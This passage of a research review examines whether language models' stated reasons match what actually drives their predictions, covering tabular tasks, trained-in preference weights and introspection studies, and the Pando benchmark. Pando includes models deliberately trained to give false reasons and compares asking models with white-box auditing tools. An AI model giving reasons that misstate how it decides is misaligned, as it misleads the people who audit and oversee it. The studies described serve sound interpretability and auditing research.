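where m is the number of features and r and s are a feature's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite ones give −1.

On a table of adults' incomes, the correlation was 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.02 for GPT-4.1-mini and −0.54 for Mistral 7B. The correlation was significantly positive for ten of about 130 combinations of model and table, and significantly negative for six. Li and colleagues conclude that models often name factors that don't drive their predictions.

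The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The prompt showed the labels and asked which features influence the label "according to your general understanding of the dataset", which is a question about the table rather than the model's own predictions. A good answer would name the columns most closely related to the label, and the stated rankings did tend to follow those relationships more closely than they followed the deletion results.

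Another problem is that STaDS measures a feature's importance by the fall in accuracy when its column is deleted. If a noise feature makes a model wrongly refuse some applicants, deleting that column raises accuracy, so STaDS ranks the feature as unimportant even though it was changing the answers. Counting changed answers instead would avoid this, and would fit Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep correct labels out of tests of faithfulness.

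The MONK's problems are useful here because their rules are known:

| | Commonest label, all 432 robots | Best of the nine models, with labelled examples | Correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 50% | 75.9% | 0.94 |
| Problem 2 | 67.1% | 71.3% | −0.37 |
| Problem 3 | 52.8% | 64.4% | −0.20 |

In 1991, the decision-tree program ID3 misclassified six of the 432 robots on problem 1. These tables have only six columns, so having many columns can't be the only reason language models do badly on tables, at least for the mostly small models in this study.

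With so few features, the correlations are also unreliable. Problem 2 depends on all six features in much the same way, so there is little to rank. Mistral 7B has a correlation of 1.00 on problem 1, but its p-values imply that it ranked only three features, and two random rankings of three features match one time in six.

### Other models, mixed tables and code

Garnelo and Czarnecki used only one model in the experiments on column count, and tried Qwen only on the two-column tasks. Their requests timed out after 60 seconds. The 475 requests in the main experiment took only 496 attempts, so nearly all of Claude's replies must have finished within that limit. A model that reasons for longer might do better. They used mostly numeric tables and converted any categories to number codes. Garnelo works for Fundamental, which develops a rival kind of model built specifically for tables.

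Broader comparisons are scarce. Çelik and Purucker report in *Why are LLMs missing on Tabular Benchmark Leaderboards?* that the standard leaderboards for tabular prediction leave out language models because of memorised tables, the cost of running the models and the choice of format. They work for Prior Labs, which makes a competing model, but they say that language models do well with at most 64 labelled rows.

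Ding's 18 business tables mix numbers and categories, and their columns have meaningful names. The small GPT-4.1 models were given at most five labelled examples in the main tests, so they relied largely on prior knowledge. In 86% of comparisons, a classical model trained on no more labelled rows than the table already had overtook the best of eight language-model set-ups. When this happened within the range tested, the classical model typically needed about 6% of the training rows.

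Putting more than a few examples in the prompt seems to add little. In Ding's tests, five examples lowered the error, but using up to 20 usually brought no steady improvement. On one of Liu and colleagues' synthetic tables, GPT-4o-mini had an average error of 0.92 with ten examples and 0.93 with 500, compared with 0.08 for linear regression. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 4,000 rows reduced its error to 0.12, so the model could represent the relationship but did not learn it from the prompt. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports large gains from training a language model on millions of synthetic tables so that it makes better use of many examples.

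Another option is to select the examples. In *Beyond the Vote* (2026), language models classify a row using similar rows retrieved from the table. On a table of telephone customers, Gemma 3 27B was right 94.8% of the time when the full table was available for retrieval, compared with 94.4% for a simple vote among the nearest rows. The retrieval step had already compared the columns, so a good score doesn't show that the language model could do so itself.

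A language model that can run programs could fit a decision tree to the table and report the tree's answers. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) separates computation inside a language model from computation in the programs it writes or calls, and counts only the first as evidence that the language model has replaced a specialised model. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), for instance, AI agents wrote code that improved most families of tabular models on 45 datasets, but the tabular models still made the predictions.

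However, code may be a better way to recover a hidden rule. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a system that has a language model propose programs and keeps the one with the fewest errors on validation examples. With 100 examples, it scored 100% on rules such as parity, which asks whether a count is odd or even, and on recognising prime numbers. Standard tabular methods failed on parity. The program that makes the predictions is also a complete statement of the rule it follows, so there is no need to ask the language model for an explanation that might not be faithful.

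## Random preferences trained into language models

Claude often failed to learn the pattern from its prompt, which made its stated rules hard to judge. Fine-tuning can reduce this problem by training a rule into the model before anyone asks about it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They then asked the models how much each consideration counted in their choices.

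The preferences belong to 100 imaginary agents, each of whom makes one kind of choice. For example, Macbeth chooses between condos, and Thor chooses between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differ on the same five numeric attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each agent, Plunkett and colleagues drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one per attribute. They fine-tuned both models on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The training examples included the options and the agent's choice, but not the weights.

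### One choice

An agent gives each option o the score

$$U(o)=\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,\frac{o_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

and chooses the option with the higher score. Here wᵢ is the agent's weight for attribute i, oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. Dividing by the range puts decibels and gallons on the same scale.

In one published prompt, Jason Bourne chooses between two central vacuum systems, A and B. The values for A and B below come from that prompt, but the ranges and weights are invented to show the arithmetic.

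| Attribute | A | B | Range | (A − B) ÷ range | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power (air watts) | 597 | 926 | 400–1,000 | −0.548 | −60 | +32.9 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 60–75 | 0.2 | +30 | +6 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 3–8 | 0.4 | −80 | −32 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 25–60 | 0.4 | +50 | +20 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | 90–100 | 0.2 | +20 | +4 |

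The contributions add up to +30.9, so Bourne chooses A, the weaker and noisier machine. This choice shows only that the sum is positive. Halving all five weights would not change any choice, so the training data contain information about the proportions of an agent's weights but not their overall size.

### Target, learned and reported weights

The random weights that determined the agents' choices are the target weights, and they make up the hidden rule. A fine-tuned model may not follow them exactly, so Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights it did follow, the learned weights. They had it make 50 new choices for each agent and fitted a logistic regression,

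$$P(\text{chooses A})=g\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i d_i\Bigr),$$

where g is the logistic function, dᵢ is the difference between the options as a share of the range, and the coefficients βᵢ are the learned weights.

To get the reported weights, the researchers showed the model a pair of options and asked it to report, without stating its decision, how heavily it had weighted each attribute on a scale from −100 to +100. They averaged ten reports for each agent. Comparing the target weights with the learned weights shows whether the model learned the rule, and comparing the learned weights with the reported weights shows whether its self-explanation is faithful.

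| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Learned weights and the untuned model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Learned weights and the fine-tuned model's reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences not trained in, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences not trained in, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

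How good is a correlation of 0.54? Suppose someone used the reported weights to predict the model's choices between random pairs. If the reports correlate with the learned weights at r for every agent, the share of correct predictions is roughly

$$1-\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

For 0.54 this gives 68%, and for 0.74 it gives 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. The reports clearly contain information about the choices but are far from a full account of them.

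That information can't come from common sense, because the weights were random. Macbeth is as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one, so knowing what most people like doesn't help. The untuned models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights, which confirms this. GPT-4o's small positive figure could come from ordinary preferences that remained after fine-tuning.

The model also made each choice and each report in a separate context, with no earlier exchanges in its prompt. Otherwise it could have read its earlier choices, noticed that Bourne kept picking long hoses, and reported a high weight for hose reach, which a person watching the same choices could do equally well.

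### Training on correct reports

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models again, this time on correct reports for 50 of the agents, and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation they cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80, though in a different experiment.

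The training counted a report as correct if it matched the target weights, not the learned ones. Plunkett and colleagues chose the targets because a model's departures from them probably lean towards common sense. If they had trained it to report the learned weights, it might have improved just by adding common sense to its answers. But this meant the training rewarded recovering the rule instead of accurately reporting the learned weights. If a model had learned to dislike noise when choosing for Bourne, the correct report would still have been +30. A model that reported every target weight exactly would correlate with the learned weights at only 0.84 or 0.87, so the trained models were already fairly close to the best they could do without knowing how they departed from the rule. Researchers can also train a model to give false reasons, as Pando does.

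A model trained on explanations of an earlier version's behaviour may still learn to explain its own. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to say how their answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed from the prompt. The training answers described an earlier version of the same model, and the model's behaviour drifted during training. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. The second round of training on preferences had no such constraint, so the result may not apply to it.

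The last two rows of the table cover 100 new agents whose preferences Plunkett and colleagues did not train into the models. To choose a cereal for Jean Valjean, for instance, the models had to rely on what they already believed about him. Training on correct reports also improved the reports about these untrained preferences. But these preferences are not random, and the models could be using the same common sense both to make the choice and to report on it.

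The models may also have learned how to use the scale. A model asked "how heavily" it weighted noise might answer 80 to mean that noise matters a lot, when the correct answer is −80 because noise counts against an option. Examples with signed weights would correct this misunderstanding without teaching the model anything new about itself.

### Introspection or a stored description

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning on Bourne's choices may also have taught a model a fact about Bourne, such as "likes long hoses", which it could later repeat without using whatever process makes the choices. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. If a model trained to take risks stopped taking them, its stored description would still be "risk-taker". The difference between introspecting and recalling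 a stored description matters most in new situations, because training can't supply a description for every one.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the source of the reports inside Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained low-rank adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model, on the choices of 100 characters. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well before it could report accurately:

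| Training step | Target and learned weights | Learned and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A model that learns to choose well therefore doesn't automatically learn to describe its choices accurately at the same time. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but the reports of those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why. Gemma 4 models didn't show the delay. Their reports improved together with their choices or not at all, and were accurate only at 31 billion parameters.

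Atkinson and colleagues suspected that reports become accurate when the model stores the preferences in early layers, where the parts that produce words can use them. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and whose reports were poor after ordinary training. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate, but training only later layers did not help.

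They also tested whether choosing and reporting relied on the same adapter parameters. For 32 new characters, they trained one small adapter on top of the step-3,000 model and another on top of the step-1,000 model, then scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to each task. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. They then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of that effect.

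This is evidence against a description stored entirely apart from the preferences. However, every faithful adapter was on the later model and every unfaithful one was on the earlier model, so other differences between the two models could have contributed to the result. Within the earlier model, the correlation between similarity and faithfulness across characters was only 0.20. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but don't depend on the process they describe.

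Sharing parameters doesn't rule out a stored fact either, because a model could store "Bourne likes long hoses" once and use it both to choose and to report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, would not count this as introspection in their strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. But it would be enough for someone who only wants to know why the model chose A, because changing the stored fact would change both the choice and the report.

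### Can another model explain it as well?

A model has privileged access to its reasons if it can learn something about them more easily than an outside observer can. Researchers often test for this by having a second model explain the first. If the second model does equally well, the first model's explanations may not require privileged access.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a large advantage for self-explanation. They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict what Qwen3-8B would answer without the hint. After training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 8.9% of the time. But a model can succeed at this task by ignoring the hint and answering the question, which doesn't require any insight into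 its own reasons.

The advantage was smaller on the table-based cases in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where self-explanations removed 30% to 36% of the errors that other models made when predicting a model's behaviour. Explanations from models of a different family that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%. These models therefore provided most of the benefit without being trained on the behaviour of the model they were explaining.

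Large gains in tests with hints may also not carry over to other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points with hints but only two on more general benchmark questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and trained models to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. The models became much better at predicting their own behaviour, but the researchers do not claim that this comes from privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

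Even a clear advantage would be open to interpretation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes a dispute over earlier experiments in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. Critics replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. Lindsey accepts that a model has special access to the concepts it has learned, but doesn't think these experiments show that it is aware of its own processing.

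Reporting weights is a harder test than predicting an answer, because silently working out one choice shows a model only whether the weighted sum is positive or negative. But Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard. They count a self-report as introspection only if an outsider could not get equally reliable information with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues point out that an outsider can estimate a model's weights by asking it for choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them.

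An observer might need only a few choices to estimate the model's weights. For each attribute, they could calculate how much more of it the chosen option had on average. If the model consistently follows a weighted sum and the attributes vary independently, estimates from ten choices would correlate with its weights at roughly 0.75 to 0.8. The model's reports after training, which were averages of ten replies, were about as accurate.

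The two original models could also provide a direct test, since they learned from the same 5,000 choices. If GPT-4o-mini's reports matched GPT-4o's learned weights as closely as GPT-4o's own reports do, the reports' accuracy would probably come from the shared training data. If GPT-4o's own reports matched more closely, that would be better evidence of self-knowledge.

### Weighted sums and rules with exceptions

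A weighted sum is unusually easy to report because it can be written in full as five numbers, which the credit union's rule cannot. Small errors also matter less in a weighted sum. If Bourne's weight for noise were +20 instead of +30, he would still choose A, and most of his other choices would stay the same. But mistaking "and" for "or" in the credit union's rule would change the decision for whole groups of applicants.

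Suppose Bourne's rule were instead "take the longer hose, but never a machine louder than 70 decibels". Noise would not affect a choice between machines at 66 and 68 decibels, but it would decide one between machines at 69 and 71. A weighted sum has to give both two-decibel gaps the same effect. The logistic regression would still produce five weights, probably including a negative one for noise, and the model would also have to give its report as five weights. The two sets of weights could then agree closely even though neither included the 70-decibel limit.

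A regression without interaction terms would fail to detect some rules, such as the welfare benefit's patient-distance condition. With equal numbers of in-patients and out-patients, it would give distance a weight near zero, however well the model had learned the condition. If the model then accurately reported that distance mattered, its report would be marked wrong.

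## Pando: language models trained to follow hidden decision trees

Five weights can't express a rule with a threshold, such as "never a machine louder than 70 decibels". Pando, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues released in April 2026, consists of 720 small language models, each fine-tuned to follow its own random decision tree built from such thresholds. It tests how well someone can work out a model's tree from a few of its answers, and whether it helps more to ask the model for its reasons or to examine its internal activity.

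### A random tree about cars

In the car-purchase scenario, a model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to buying it. Five of the ten features have two values, and five are integers:

| Two-valued features | Integer features |
|---|---|
| Brand: Toyota or BMW | Year: 2000 to 2025 |
| Colour: black or white | Horsepower: 100 to 600 |
| Drivetrain: front-wheel or all-wheel | Miles per gallon: 10 to 60 |
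| Interior: leather or cloth | Seats: 2 to 9 |
| Condition: new or used | Price: $5,000 to $100,000 |

The other two scenarios, about whether to watch a film and whether a request to an AI system violates policy, have the same mix of features. For models trained without reasons, no method's accuracy differs by more than five points between scenarios.

To make a rule of depth d, a program picks d features at random and builds a complete tree in which every path from top to bottom tests each feature once. Different branches can test the features in different orders and use different thresholds. Each test splits the cars roughly in half. The program then randomly labels each of the 2ᵈ endpoints (leaves) yes or no, keeping the overall share of yes between 40% and 60%.

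This balance excludes some very ordinary rules. Suppose a depth-2 tree tests condition and price. Each of its four leaves covers about a quarter of the cars, so exactly two leaves have to be yes. There are six ways to choose them:

| Leaves labelled yes | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Both new, or both used | Depends on condition alone |
| Both cheap, or both expensive | Depends on price alone, if new and used cars have the same price threshold |
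| New and cheap plus used and expensive, or the reverse | Exclusive-or |

No depth-2 tree in Pando can express a plain "and" or a plain "or". "Buy if the car is new and cheap" would approve only a quarter of the cars, which is too few, and the same rule with "or" would approve three quarters, which is too many. The table also implies that between one third and two thirds of depth-2 trees need only one feature. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) checked 80 of the car models on 100 test rows each. A single feature reproduced the whole rule for 10 of the 20 models at depth 2, two of 20 at depth 3 and none at depth 4. So Zhong and colleagues' statement that each rule depends on exactly d features is wrong for many of the shallower trees.

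The models are copies of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned each one with low-rank adapters on 100,000 rows. They wrote the rows as sentences using about 1,000 templates, and tested the models with a sentence format not used in training. They kept only the models that labelled more than 95% of 2,000 validation rows correctly, which were about nine in ten.

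The guarantor example showed that a model can pass a 95% accuracy cutoff with a wrong rule. This is less likely here because the features vary independently and the splits are even. At depth 4, each leaf covers about 6% of the cars, so a model that got a whole leaf wrong would usually fail. A model that misplaces one of the tree's thresholds is harder to exclude. A test just above the leaves applies to about an eighth of the cars, so a model that misjudges a tenth of those loses only 1.25 percentage points of accuracy.

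Zhong and colleagues train the rule into the model's weights, so the prompt only describes a car. Writing the rule in the prompt would have made training unnecessary, but a tool that reads the model's internal activity might then simply pick up the rule's words, which wouldn't show that it can find a rule the model has learned. The researchers need the model's answers to follow a decision tree, but they don't assume that the weights contain anything shaped like one.

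### True reasons, no reasons and false reasons

All 720 models learned to answer yes or no, but they differ in what followed the answer during training. Each combination of scenario, depth and condition has 20 models.

| Training condition | Example, for a rule that approves new cars |
|---|---|
| True reasons | "yes, because condition = New" |
| No reasons | "yes" |
| False reasons | "yes, because color = White" |

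To create the false reasons, the program generates a second tree of the same depth from features that the planted rule doesn't use. The model learns to give the answer from the planted rule and the reason from the second tree.

These conditions address a problem that Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If a white-box tool helps a researcher predict what a model will do, but the model would have revealed as much when asked, the tool's success doesn't show that looking inside the model was worthwhile. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI investigators look for hidden behaviours in models, gives reason to worry about this. Five white-box tools raised the investigators' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models and made almost no difference on another. Even at their best, they did worse than the best black-box tools.

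Zhong and colleagues say that comparison has its own weakness, because the investigators could use a black-box tool extensively, whereas the sparse autoencoder readings covered a fixed set of 50 prompts. In Pando, every method works from the same ten rows.

Zhong and colleagues also state the confounder as a mathematical bound. Let D be the labelled rows, V the reasons the model gives, W the output of a white-box tool, X a new row and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in parentheses, along with X. Then

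$$0\;\le\;\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The term I, a conditional mutual information, measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already has the rows, the reasons and the new case. If the reasons reveal the whole rule, I is zero and the tool cannot improve the best possible prediction.

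The lower bound holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the upper bound, suppose that, given the other evidence, the answer is yes with probability p. The best guess is then right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. If the tool's output changes p to p′, the average gain in accuracy is at most the average of |p′ − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that average is at most the square root in the formula.

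The bound is loose when I is above zero. A tool that supplied only 0.005 nats of information, less than 1% of what a fair yes/no answer contains, could in principle raise accuracy by five percentage points. The bound also applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor may overlook a pattern in the ten rows, in which case a tool that points to the pattern will improve predictions without adding any information.

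The main experiments also don't measure the difference in the formula, because the methods that use a white-box tool don't receive the model's reasons. The experiments compare rows plus reasons with rows plus a tool. Measuring what a tool adds to the reasons would require giving a method both.

### From ten rows to a rule in words

According to the project's documentation, the test uses 100 cars for each model, half of which get a yes. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, receives ten random cars, the fine-tuned model's answers to them, and the output of at most one method on those ten cars. It then writes a short rule in words. It isn't told that the rule is a tree, and its instructions include "Use Occam's Razor". A second model, GPT-4.1, applies the written rule to the other 90 cars. Held-out accuracy is the share of those 90 on which the result matches the fine-tuned model's answer.

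Zhong and colleagues ask a model for its reasons by starting its reply with its own answer and the word "because", then letting it write ten more tokens (word pieces). They do this for each of the ten cars.

Their other score, field F1, checks whether GPT-5.1's rule names the right features ("fields" in Pando). Let G be the set of features that matter and P the set that the written rule mentions. Then

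$$\text{precision}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A feature belongs to G if giving it a new random value changes the output more than 1% of the time. This excludes features that a tree tests without affecting its output, so the one-feature trees at depth 2 don't distort the score.

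Field F1 ignores thresholds and the way conditions fit together, and can therefore disagree with accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran the test with relevance patching five times on one car model, whose depth-3 tree uses miles per gallon, interior and horsepower. In this table, the F1 scores follow from the features named in each rule:

| Run | Features in GPT-5.1's rule | Field F1 | Held-out accuracy |
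|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interior, price | 40% | 76% |
| 2 | Interior, price, miles per gallon | 67% | 87% |
| 3 | Interior, condition, drivetrain | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | Miles per gallon | 50% | 57% |
| 5 | Interior, price | 40% | 77% |

Run 4 names only a correct feature and has a higher F1 than runs 1 and 5, but its predictions are much less accurate. Runs 1 and 5 rely on price, which the tree doesn't use, so most of their accuracy presumably comes from the interior.

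The table also shows how noisy the test is for a single model. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 87% with the same car model and method, because GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule on almost every run. The main results average over 240 models per condition, which removes much of this noise, but a result from one run on one model is unreliable.

### What each source of information added

These are the average held-out accuracies. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

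| GPT-5.1 receives the ten rows and | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 75.8% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

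Comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons between columns, because each condition has its own set of random trees. The first row varies by two points across columns, even though GPT-5.1 was given no reasons in that row.

When the reasons the models give are true, asking for them raises accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 6.4 for relevance patching. Because of the elicitation confounder, a researcher who tried relevance patching without questioning the models might credit the tool with a discovery they could have made just by asking.

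The 81.8% probably understates what true reasons can reveal. A reason at depth 4 contains four conditions, and ten tokens leave room for perhaps one or two. If the reasons were complete, they would name every relevant feature and GPT-5.1 would only have to copy them, but field F1 was 80.5%. Testing longer replies would show how much of the shortfall comes from the ten-token limit.

False reasons lower accuracy surprisingly little, from 75.0% to 73.1%, which is within the margin of error. Field F1 falls more clearly, from 64.2% to 56.2%. GPT-5.1 is somewhat misled, as its rules mention features from the false tree at a rate of 21.8%, compared with 15.2% expected by chance.

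The effect may be small partly because the false reasons contradict one another. The model's answer comes from one tree and its reason from another, so white paint can be the reason for a yes on one car and for a no on the next. With complete reasons, almost every set of ten rows at depth 1 would contain such a contradiction, and so would about three quarters of the sets at depth 4. GPT-5.1 could detect this and rely on the rows instead. A model whose false reasons were consistent with its answers would be a harder test, and a more realistic one if the concern is deliberate deception.

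Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model sometimes gave useful information even when its fine-tuning data included no reasons. This resembles the finding that GPT-4o could partly report preferences it had learned only from choices. The gain from asking was about three points at depths 1 and 2 and zero at depths 3 and 4.

Among the white-box methods, only relevance patching and gradients improved on the rows alone in all three conditions. The others stayed within about a point of that baseline, except circuit tracing, which did worse in two conditions. Zhong and colleagues tried several versions of some of these methods and reported the best of each family in their main results, so an unlucky choice of version is unlikely to explain why the other methods didn't help. A better explanation comes from an analysis of the methods' scores, which found that only those from relevance patching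 and gradients depend strongly on whether a feature is in the planted rule.

When the stated reasons are false, relevance patching beats asking by 5.6 points, but more persistent questioning might have narrowed the gap. Zhong and colleagues asked in only one way. They didn't ask a model which features it uses, ask it follow-up questions or let it finish a long reason. The conditions control which reasons a model has learned to give, but not everything a questioner could learn from it.

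### Why depth 4 defeats every method

The overall averages combine easy rules with nearly impossible ones. These are the results by depth for models trained without reasons:

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, rows alone | 94.4% | 83.9% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| Accuracy, relevance patching | 96.6% | 90.4% | 70.9% | 60.8% |
| Accuracy, copying the most similar of the ten rows | 72.8% | 67.4% | 61.1% | 59.0% |
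| Field F1, rows alone | 92.5% | 75.5% | 44.5% | 34.0% |
| Field F1, relevance patching | 98.6% | 90.2% | 67.9% | 56.7% |

At depth 1, ten rows are usually enough to identify the feature the tree uses. About 8% of the time, though, another feature also separates the yes answers from the no answers perfectly, most often an integer with a threshold that happens to split the rows the same way. In those cases GPT-5.1 can't tell from the rows which feature is the right one, but relevance patching usually identifies it.

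The gain in accuracy is largest at depths 2 and 3, about 6.5 points at each. If half the depth-2 trees need only one feature and are as easy as depth-1 trees, the other half average about 73% with rows alone and 84% with relevance patching. Most of that other half are exclusive-or rules, which are hard to spot in ten rows with ten features. They are easier to spot once someone knows which two features matter, because the ten rows usually include all four combinations of those features.

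At depth 4, knowing the features isn't enough. The tree has 16 leaves, so ten rows leave at least six of them unseen, and on average more than eight. Imagine someone who knows every feature and threshold in the tree, learns the label of a leaf only when one of the ten rows lands there, and guesses on the others. If all the leaves are the same size, this person's expected accuracy is

$$1-\tfrac12\left(1-2^{-d}\right)^{10},$$

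which gives nearly 100% at depth 1, 97% at depth 2, 87% at depth 3 and 74% at depth 4. Knowing that the labels are balanced would improve some of the guesses, but GPT-5.1 had no such information. The average over the four depths is about 89%, a fairer standard for the scores in the main table than 100%.

Relevance patching reaches 60.8% at depth 4, well below even 74%, because it doesn't reveal all the features either. The rules written with its help name only 46.2% of the relevant features (recall), although 80.8% of the features they name are relevant (precision). With rows alone, precision is 50.1%, not far above the 40% that random choices would achieve when four of the ten features matter.

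Precision and recall are more informative here than field F1. A rule that mentioned all ten features would have an F1 of 18% at depth 1 but 57% at depth 4, slightly more than relevance patching achieved.

Copying the answer of the most similar row, without using any rule, gives 59.0% at depth 4, which is higher than the score for rows alone and within the margin of error of the score for relevance patching. Wang and colleagues also calculated how well the best rule about a single feature would do on the car models. The average at depth 4 was 70.5%, higher than any method's score. They chose each rule using all 100 answers, which inflates the figure, and nobody could reliably pick the right rule from ten rows. Still, the result suggests that the methods often missed even the most useful single feature.

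### A search that never looks inside the model

GPT-5.1 may not be making the best use of the ten rows. To find out how much information the rows contain, Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, 50,000 at each depth from 1 to 4. It discards every tree that gets any of the ten answers wrong, and the remaining trees vote on each of the other 90 cars. If fewer than five trees remain, the program gives the more common answer among the ten.

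A random tree will match ten yes/no answers about once in 1,024 tries. Around 200 of the 200,000 trees would therefore survive by luck alone, a sign of how little ten rows say about a rule. Even so, the vote does well:

| | True reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GPT-5.1 with rows alone | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy, tree search | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy, GPT-5.1 with relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
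| Field F1, tree search | 66.6% | 68.0% | 70.7% |
| Field F1, GPT-5.1 with relevance patching | 75.7% | 78.4% | 75.6% |

Relevance patching beats the search by only 0.2 points in the false-reasons condition, where a white-box tool should be most valuable. The search uses neither the model's reasons nor its weights, so much of the apparent gain from looking inside the model can also come from analyzing the same ten answers more carefully.

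The search has an unfair advantage because it assumes that the rule is a tree with at most four levels, which an auditor of a real model would not know. GPT-5.1 wasn't told this either, and telling it would be an easy way to find out how much of the difference comes from that assumption. Relevance patching still scores five to ten points higher than the search on field F1, so it seems to identify features that the search misses. The two approaches might work well together if the search gave more votes to trees that use features with high relevance scores, much as RuleSHAP steers its trees towards features with high SHAP values. An automated search for better methods tried something similar by giving GPT-5.1 a list of candidate one-feature rules.

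White-box tools are also less useful when it is easy to get more answers from the model. With only three labelled rows, relevance patching beats using the rows alone by about ten points when the reasons are absent or false, but this lead shrinks as the number of rows grows to 50. Anyone who can calculate relevance scores has the model on their own computer and can easily ask it about more cars.

They could also choose which cars to ask about. Changing one feature of a car and checking whether the answer changes directly tests whether that feature matters for that car. Doing this for all ten features of all ten cars would take 100 more questions and provide a black-box counterpart to the relevance scores. Pando doesn't allow this because every method has to use the same random rows. Using the same rows makes the comparison between tools fair, but it also excludes the simplest alternative to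 them. Zhong and colleagues describe choosing the rows as a natural next step.

Zhong and colleagues trust Pando's negative results more than its positive ones. Each feature appears in the prompt as its own word or number, so a method can score a feature by adding up the scores of those words. A real model's decision may depend on something no single word expresses, such as whether a request seems suspicious, and then the method would have no obvious words to add up. Karvonen and colleagues, who also score tools by how much they improve on a predictor without them, say it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

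## Why gradient methods did better in Pando, and what retraining changed

Zhong and colleagues think relevance patching and gradients did better than Pando's other white-box methods because both measure how a model uses a feature, while the others mostly reflect the content of the input. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues suggested that training had damaged the models, which may have made some of the tools less effective.

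### What each method reads

In one published example, Zhong and colleagues trained a depth-1 model to buy a car if it is used. The model answers yes when shown a used white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, priced at $37,259.

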